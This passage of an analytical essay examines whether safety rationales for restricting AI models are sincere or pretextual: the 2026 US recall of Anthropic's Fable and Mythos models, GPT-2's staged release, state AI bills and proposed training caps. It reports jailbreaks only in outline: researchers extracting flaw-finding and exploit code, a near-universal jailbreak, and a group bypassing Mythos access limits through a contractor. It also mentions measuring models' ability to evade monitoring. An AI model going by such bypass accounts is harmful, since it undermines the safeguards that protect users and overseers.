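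Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons.

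The deemed export rule also covers foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. The only safe course was to shut out everyone, because Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality and Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

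The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw. Another Lawfare article argues that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at American labs, because up to 70 per cent of the labs' technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover.

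The shutdown for Americans was deliberate. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, an American official says Dario Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, keeping the models from foreigners was at most part of the aim, and export law was the available means of recalling them. That would make the legal ground close to a pretext, even if the fear of a jailbreak was sincere.

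It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an "export". BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally is not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's replies, never its weights or code. The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay's counterargument is that the deemed export rule already exempts compiled software, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the original code.

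Commerce was not consistent about this either. In June 2026 it required a licence before a Canadian could use Fable, but it let Chinese companies keep renting restricted chips remotely until November. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The government's case

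Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the public heard the reasons from other people. The fullest account came on 13 June in a social media post by David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks said that the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw. He denied that the order was connected with Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the government.

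Other officials were angrier. A senior official complained about Anthropic's reaction to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork" (*They screwed us*).

The warning is more credible because it came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, and therefore stood to lose from a recall. However, Jassy may not have expected the government to react so strongly to his call.

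Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also found problems. Xander Davies, who leads its testing of safeguards, said on 9 June that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team got harmful answers out of Fable within a few hours. The institute had no obvious reason to want Anthropic punished, but it isn't clear that its finding influenced the order.

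Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). An official told Axios that the National Security Agency and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate.

### Anthropic's answer

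Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found only a minor gap. The researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says that the safeguards had blocked this work only out of caution, and that the technique gave no access to Mythos's special abilities.

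Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was reportedly dissatisfied with the first fixes, but this does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's account, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

The two sides mostly disagree about what an easy demonstration proves. If the technique works only on easy tasks, it matters little, because weaker models can do those tasks without a jailbreak. If it also works on hard tasks, the comparison with weaker models is irrelevant. The same jailbreak would then be more dangerous in Fable than in Haiku, because Fable's safeguards restrict much more capability. That would be a reasonable ground for treating Anthropic differently from its rivals. Testers could settle the question by trying the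 technique on hard tasks. Anthropic says it did not find that the technique works on them, and the government has published no results.

### The case for another motive

Some officials did not sound neutral about Anthropic. Hegseth responded to the order by saying that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. An official told Axios, "They screwed us." Officials also resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

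The remark suggests that some of the dispute was about deference, since a company cannot fix an engineering fault by being more polite. Still, a regulator can reasonably care whether a company takes warnings seriously.

The government also singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. One expert quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The libertarian Cato Institute feared that labs would constantly have to worry about the next "creative" enforcement decision.

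Secrecy encouraged these suspicions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps Anthropic had to take and the likelihood that other models shared the problem. Commerce did not publish its letter, which became public through Bloomberg. Two days before the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Commerce's own model testers had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If so, the officials best placed to support the rationale could not do so in public.

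### Comparing OpenAI

OpenAI's treatment is the nearest thing to a test of whether hostility to Anthropic drove the order. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared it for a broad launch by 8 July. So a company with better relations with the administration also had to hold back a model, for about 12 days compared with 18 days of controls on Anthropic. This suggests that officials were really worried about models that can hack, since they had no need to delay OpenAI if they only wanted to punish Anthropic.

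The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a letter threatening prosecution three days after launching. By late June the administration also had a reason to look even-handed. Still, the controls ended soon after Anthropic built a better filter, as Sacks had said they would. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters need no formal approval from the Defense Department, so Hegseth's pleasure at the order is weak evidence of who caused it.

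The likeliest reading is mixed motives. Officials had a real fear, and their poor opinion of Anthropic probably made them act faster and more harshly than they would have against a company they trusted. Four factual disputes stand in the way of a firmer conclusion:

- **The refusal.** Sacks says that Amodei refused to fix the flaw. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse.
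- **The approval.** Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved Fable's release. Officials say that the company failed to honour the executive order on testing.
- **China.** The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this in their talks about the jailbreak. Officials had, however, threatened export controls a few weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to Mythos.
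- **The tests.** The public does not know what the government's own evaluation found.

The dispute about China matters most for explaining why the order restricted foreigners. That restriction is an odd response to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. It makes more sense as a response to a leak to China, although such a leak would not have required restricting Canadians.

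### Obeying under protest

Anthropic complied within hours but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It then did more than the letter required. It trained a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power.

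Anthropic had called for giving the government the power to block unsafe models, so it may have felt some duty to obey. Even if it felt none, the threatened penalties would probably have been enough to make it comply, because the company is easy to find and both models ran only on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled.

Fable's customers could not get around the order, whatever they thought of its rationale. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software usually lacks. Unlike the encryption program PGP, Fable had one in the computers that served it.

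### The security specialists

More than 100 security specialists and executives signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) quotes their view that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They thought Chinese models were only months behind and that taking a strong tool from defenders would help America's adversaries. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future.

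These arguments are mostly about the danger and the remedy, not the government's motive. That makes them more useful than most of the criticism, because they would hold even if every official involved had acted in good faith. Many signatories use such models for a living, so they had a stake in the outcome. Many also said they regularly used other models for the same work, so they could probably manage without Fable.

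### European governments

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for Europe to have its own AI.

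Few of them claimed the danger was invented. Regnier called it a "shared challenge". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) came closer to alleging a pretext, saying that the "existential risk" narrative serves to justify locking down advanced models and limits competition. However, the American government had cited the danger of hacking rather than human extinction in this case.

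The main European complaint was that Washington could cut Europe off without warning. Konrad Rieck, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, said that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons". A European official who fully believed the jailbreak explanation would still have worried about that. Sudden, unexplained action by an ally can therefore damage international support even when nobody disbelieves the rationale.

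European experts disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of the University of Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Fable and should secure access through contracts, tied to data centre investments and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said that the French company Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the necessary data centres and power stations.

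Governments had done much less than they said. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the EU had scaled back its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, the act directly affects only public purchasing, and almost any foreign supplier could still qualify.

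The order may also have undermined sales of American AI abroad, which the administration runs a programme to promote. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told reporters that "arbitrarily and abruptly" removing the best models from foreign use showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)).

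### Did customers switch?

Every Fable customer had to stop using the model for nearly three weeks, so the shutdown could have been a good natural experiment. If it destroyed trust in American suppliers, use of Fable after 1 July should have stayed low abroad and recovered less in Europe than in the United States. No usage figures that would show this have surfaced. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so the easiest switch was to another Claude model.

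The available evidence is about how European firms spread their purchases. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as well as American and European ones, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Firms that buy from several countries lose less when one country cuts off a supplier. But they also do it to get better prices and to match models to tasks, and the article does not show that any firm started buying this way because of the order.

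Other firms resisted the call for sovereignty. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully localised infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Meyers and other analysts told Raconteur that most European companies choose on performance and price, and that sovereignty matters more to those with valuable trade secrets or strict regulators.

Lawfare names Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think as examples of countries already building on Chinese open-weight models. Each model takes months to develop, so the June order probably had little to do with these choices. It probably also had little to do with the rise in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic, which began in late 2024.

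Verasight's poll during the shutdown suggests that most Americans were not paying attention. The people who loudly disbelieved the government were specialists, competitors, foreign politicians and policy analysts. Many ordinary users may have noticed only that a product had disappeared.

### A secret testing framework

The executive order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary testing framework, under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

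Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. This is a large gap if the danger is hacking and the open models are only months behind. The innocent explanation is that a voluntary American scheme can't do much about a Chinese laboratory. But the omission also means that the government checks American firms' closed models while anyone can download an unchecked rival.

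In September a coalition of groups from the left and right demanded publication of the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That looks like the start of regulatory capture, since firms that see the rules first may help shape them. But officials would also naturally show a testing scheme to the companies whose models they planned to test.

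Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on the suit and on fears that the framework could conceal manipulation and corruption. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

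Some secrecy is defensible, because a published list of the hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them or show attackers what to look for. But neither risk explains why the government would hide the procedure, the deadlines or a company's right of appeal. The National Research Council committee made much the same distinction about encryption in the 1990s.

### Voluntary testing or a licence?

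In the executive order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later his Commerce secretary required a licence for two of them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the recall, the request to OpenAI and the government's later approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written by a former supporter of lighter rules, also calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

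The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a power without published standards or court review.

The June arrangement is not strictly licensing, because a company may release a model without permission and risk a letter from Commerce, whereas a licensing law would make that release illegal. In practice the difference is small for a company with billions at stake, and officials have encouraged companies to see it that way. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the pathway in the executive order.

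Anthropic got its models back on terms that let Lutnick reimpose the controls if the company failed to honour its commitments or if circumstances changed. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick listed those commitments as detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. His letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and provided no hearing or appeal. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case had objected to the same kind of open-ended discretion.

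In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the March memorandum calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, explicitly threatened to use export controls and other executive tools to check the behaviour of AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

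The threat probably improves compliance, because a company that doubts the government's reasons now knows better what could happen if it refuses. It also gives sceptics better evidence than they had in June, because a senior official was describing export controls, which Congress wrote to keep technology from foreign adversaries, as a way to manage American companies. Michael may have meant only companies that behave dangerously. His remark is also weaker evidence about the June order than about the next one, since he works for the Pentagon and Commerce sent the letter to Anthropic.

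## Safety limits proposed by AI companies themselves

AI companies hold back some of their own models, and they sometimes ask legislators to restrict the whole industry. People who doubt a company's safety rationale usually suspect that the company is either advertising or seeking rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971, the economist George Stigler set out the theory behind the suspicion about competitors. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Scholars now attach the phrase "regulatory capture" to his work, though he never used it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In his account, politicians supply regulation and industries pay for it with campaign money, jobs and help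 turning out voters. Ordinary voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few dollars. Firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. One such barrier is a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement.

Stigler's evidence included limits on truck weights in the 1930s. The limits were stricter in states with short railway hauls, where trucks competed most with trains, so he inferred that the railways were behind them. Carrigan and Coglianese report that states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have set the same limits. They add that Stigler assumed, but did not establish, that private and public interests conflict.

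Bruce Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how people with moral and commercial motives can support the same regulation. He wrote it in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists want bars closed on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want them closed so they can sell illegal liquor to the bars' customers. Regulators like the law because it is easy to administer.

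A bootlegger's presence in the coalition is therefore weak evidence of whether the Baptists are right about drink, or of whose support got the law passed. Motives are even harder to judge in AI because one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Anthropic now sells its models to businesses that value a cautious supplier. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI and described company executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest in the argument too.

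### GPT-2: withheld for nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, and released only its smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's later report, describes the company's concerns about fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in November.

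Many academics thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the underlying techniques, reported their charge that OpenAI's only reason was "to try to generate media hype". He did not endorse it, because he thought the danger was real and expected people to use the model for disinformation. But he doubted that withholding it was the right response. He estimated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month to reproduce the model would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government could easily pay this, while the small organisations trying to detect its propaganda might not be able to. He also thought a delay of a couple of months would give people time to prepare, and he ended up undecided.

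His estimate held up. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed such models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also announced that he would release a copy. After talking to OpenAI's staff he decided against it, because he thought the field needed a habit of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. His copy was also weaker than he had first thought. Nobody could have punished these students, so only the gain and the felt duty in the earlier inequality mattered. Leahy's decision is a rare case of someone complying with an AI restriction because he came to trust the people who set it.

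OpenAI reported its findings when it released the full model:

- Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.
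- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the worry was fake, because OpenAI had withheld the best version for most of that period and admitted that it could not know of every threat. But the small gain in credibility between the two largest versions suggests that OpenAI had little to lose by releasing the full model in August. By November other groups had published larger models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

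Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "historical examples" of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was generating them with its gradual release of GPT-2. In February OpenAI had called the gradual release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The publicity was useful to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. The decision probably combined a sincere but speculative worry with a wish to set a precedent, and the attention was probably welcome.

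Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that when Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

### Claude Mythos: withheld from most customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the general public. It claimed a much more specific danger than OpenAI had. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before attackers had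 similar tools.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing", much the same charge that OpenAI had faced seven years earlier. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model widely. The security company AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, reported that small, freely available models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had given those models the relevant pieces of code, and locating the right piece among millions of lines is a large part of finding a flaw.

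Much of Anthropic's claim could be checked, because software makers can confirm a reported flaw and fix it. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of each report. If Anthropic later released a report, anyone could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it had not been written after the fact. Mozilla soon credited Mythos with finding 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders responding to the attack, so the result is weaker evidence about well-guarded targets.

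The hacking ability was therefore real, but by the end of April the same institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable, and OpenAI was selling that model to the public with safeguards. This supports the security specialists who in June called Anthropic's Mythos models "not uniquely good".

Marketing and danger are hard to separate here, because a model that frightens a bank's security team is also one the bank wants to buy. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos, but the companies it admitted included some of the largest potential customers. The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere is that the restriction suited the stated danger. It gave early access to the people who had to fix the flaws, and it made the same class of model generally available in June, once it thought its filters could block hacking requests. The government ordered that release taken offline three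 days later.

Bloomberg reported in April that a small group in a private online forum had used a contractor's access to get around Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos model. The group was apparently curious about the model, not trying to make a point about Anthropic's motives.

### Asking for law, then fighting the bill

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. A licence is the kind of entry barrier Stigler described, so his request is some of the best evidence for the capture charge. A month later, however, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, even though the company favoured regulation in general.

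In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety rules on developers of large AI models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Meta had a further reason to oppose it, because it published its models' weights and could not shut down other people's copies.

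Anthropic asked for amendments to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, many of them against their employers' position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

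In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out the audits and liability in his earlier bill. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to similar European or federal arrangements, and technology trade groups opposed the bill. Newsom signed it in September.

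New York's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as a risk to smaller companies, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support.

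| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Companies or owners in favour | Musk, and Anthropic with reservations | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, once amended |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Trade groups; OpenAI wanted an alternative route | Many of the same investors and trade groups |
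| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |

### Sacks's accusation and what capture predicts

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

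The biggest companies fought SB 1047, and the size thresholds in these bills exempt newcomers and burden incumbents. This is mostly the opposite of what we would expect if Sacks were right, since large companies should then have lobbied for the bills and small ones should have borne the burden. Many start-ups and their investors opposed the bills despite the exemption. Some feared that a successful company would eventually cross the threshold, or that large developers would stop publishing models that start-ups build on.

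Industry money also went mainly to groups opposing AI safety laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws and favours a single national standard. It raised $125 million that year, and its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up a separate group in California with tens of millions more. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Companies that wanted to use safety law against their rivals would be unlikely to spend several times as much opposing it as supporting it.

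The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible against Anthropic alone, but Anthropic can't have gained much from SB 53. A company can gain from a rule that costs it less than its rivals, and SB 53 cost Anthropic almost nothing because it already published a safety framework. But nearly all the firms above the law's threshold had promised such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so the law raised their costs only slightly. Because SB 53 also required little of Anthropic, the company's endorsement doesn't show that it was sincere.

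Companies may have captured these laws by weakening them rather than by obtaining them in the first place. Their lobbying helped reduce SB 1047's audits and lawsuits to SB 53's requirement to publish documents that most of them had already promised. A fine of $1 million means little to a company with billions in revenue. Carrigan and Coglianese explain that later economists modified Stigler's theory to say that politicians balance all the groups that can help or hurt them, and SB 53 looks like that kind of balance. Among Americans, 43 per cent think that companies' proposals mainly serve the companies, and 9 per cent think they mainly protect the public. If these cases are typical, the cynics are right that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, but the resulting rules are too weak, which is no reason to think the danger is invented.

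Disbelief still had consequences. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Sacks had pressed for federal action against those laws. An official who thinks a safety law is a company's commercial strategy has an obvious reason to attack it, though Sacks would probably have wanted one national standard even if he had believed Anthropic.

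### Shared limits: the proposals of November 2026

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Altman and Brockman took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future fifteen months earlier.

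On the same day, Amodei called for binding law. VandeHei and Allen (2026) list his suggestions in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the labs, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or release. OpenAI's essay was vaguer. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

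Sacks again alleged "regulatory capture", arguing that Amodei's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses running many small custom models cannot. If the rules covered everyone, small companies would bear a much larger burden relative to their revenue. For example, if audits and resident evaluators cost $10 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million would pay half. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as California's does, no covered company would pay more than 2 per cent. But an exemption brings back Newsom's objection. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. Exempting small developers makes a rule look less like regulatory capture, but it also reduces the protection the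 rule provides.

OpenAI's proposed shared cap raises a different suspicion, that it would work like a cartel, in which rivals agree to produce less. The cap wouldn't keep out newcomers, who are far below it, but every lab would save on training costs if the others also held back. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, so the labs have asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request "a ruse". But a sincere safety agreement would need the same exemption, because companies that fear losing a race can't slow down safely unless their rivals do. The request therefore doesn't show which kind of agreement the labs want. An outside inspector with power over the labs would help distinguish the two, since companies forming a cartel wouldn't want one.

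### Kaplan's reply and the choice of yardstick

Pachocki's measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of writing. The loss measures, on a logarithmic scale, how badly the model predicts each token on average, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Pachocki expected transformative new abilities when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7. If he was using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from.

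The choice of measure could favour one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss, the average surprise per token. Two equally good models might each accumulate 100 units of surprise over the same passage. If one splits it into 125 tokens, its loss is 0.8, and if the other uses 150, its loss is 0.67. A cap of 0.7 would stop the second model but not the first, so an uncorrected cap would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Pachocki intended this, and he did propose using other measurements as well. Labs could also correct for the difference by measuring surprise per word.

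Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did not accuse OpenAI of rigging anything. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate. He then gave three reasons why loss alone would make a bad limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

1. Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first.
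2. Companies could cheat at almost no cost, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong.
3. A cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan wanted to track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He argued that a limit based on loss alone would be too easy to get round, and his additions would make it stricter. This counts against the suspicion that he criticized the measure because it might have restricted his own company first.

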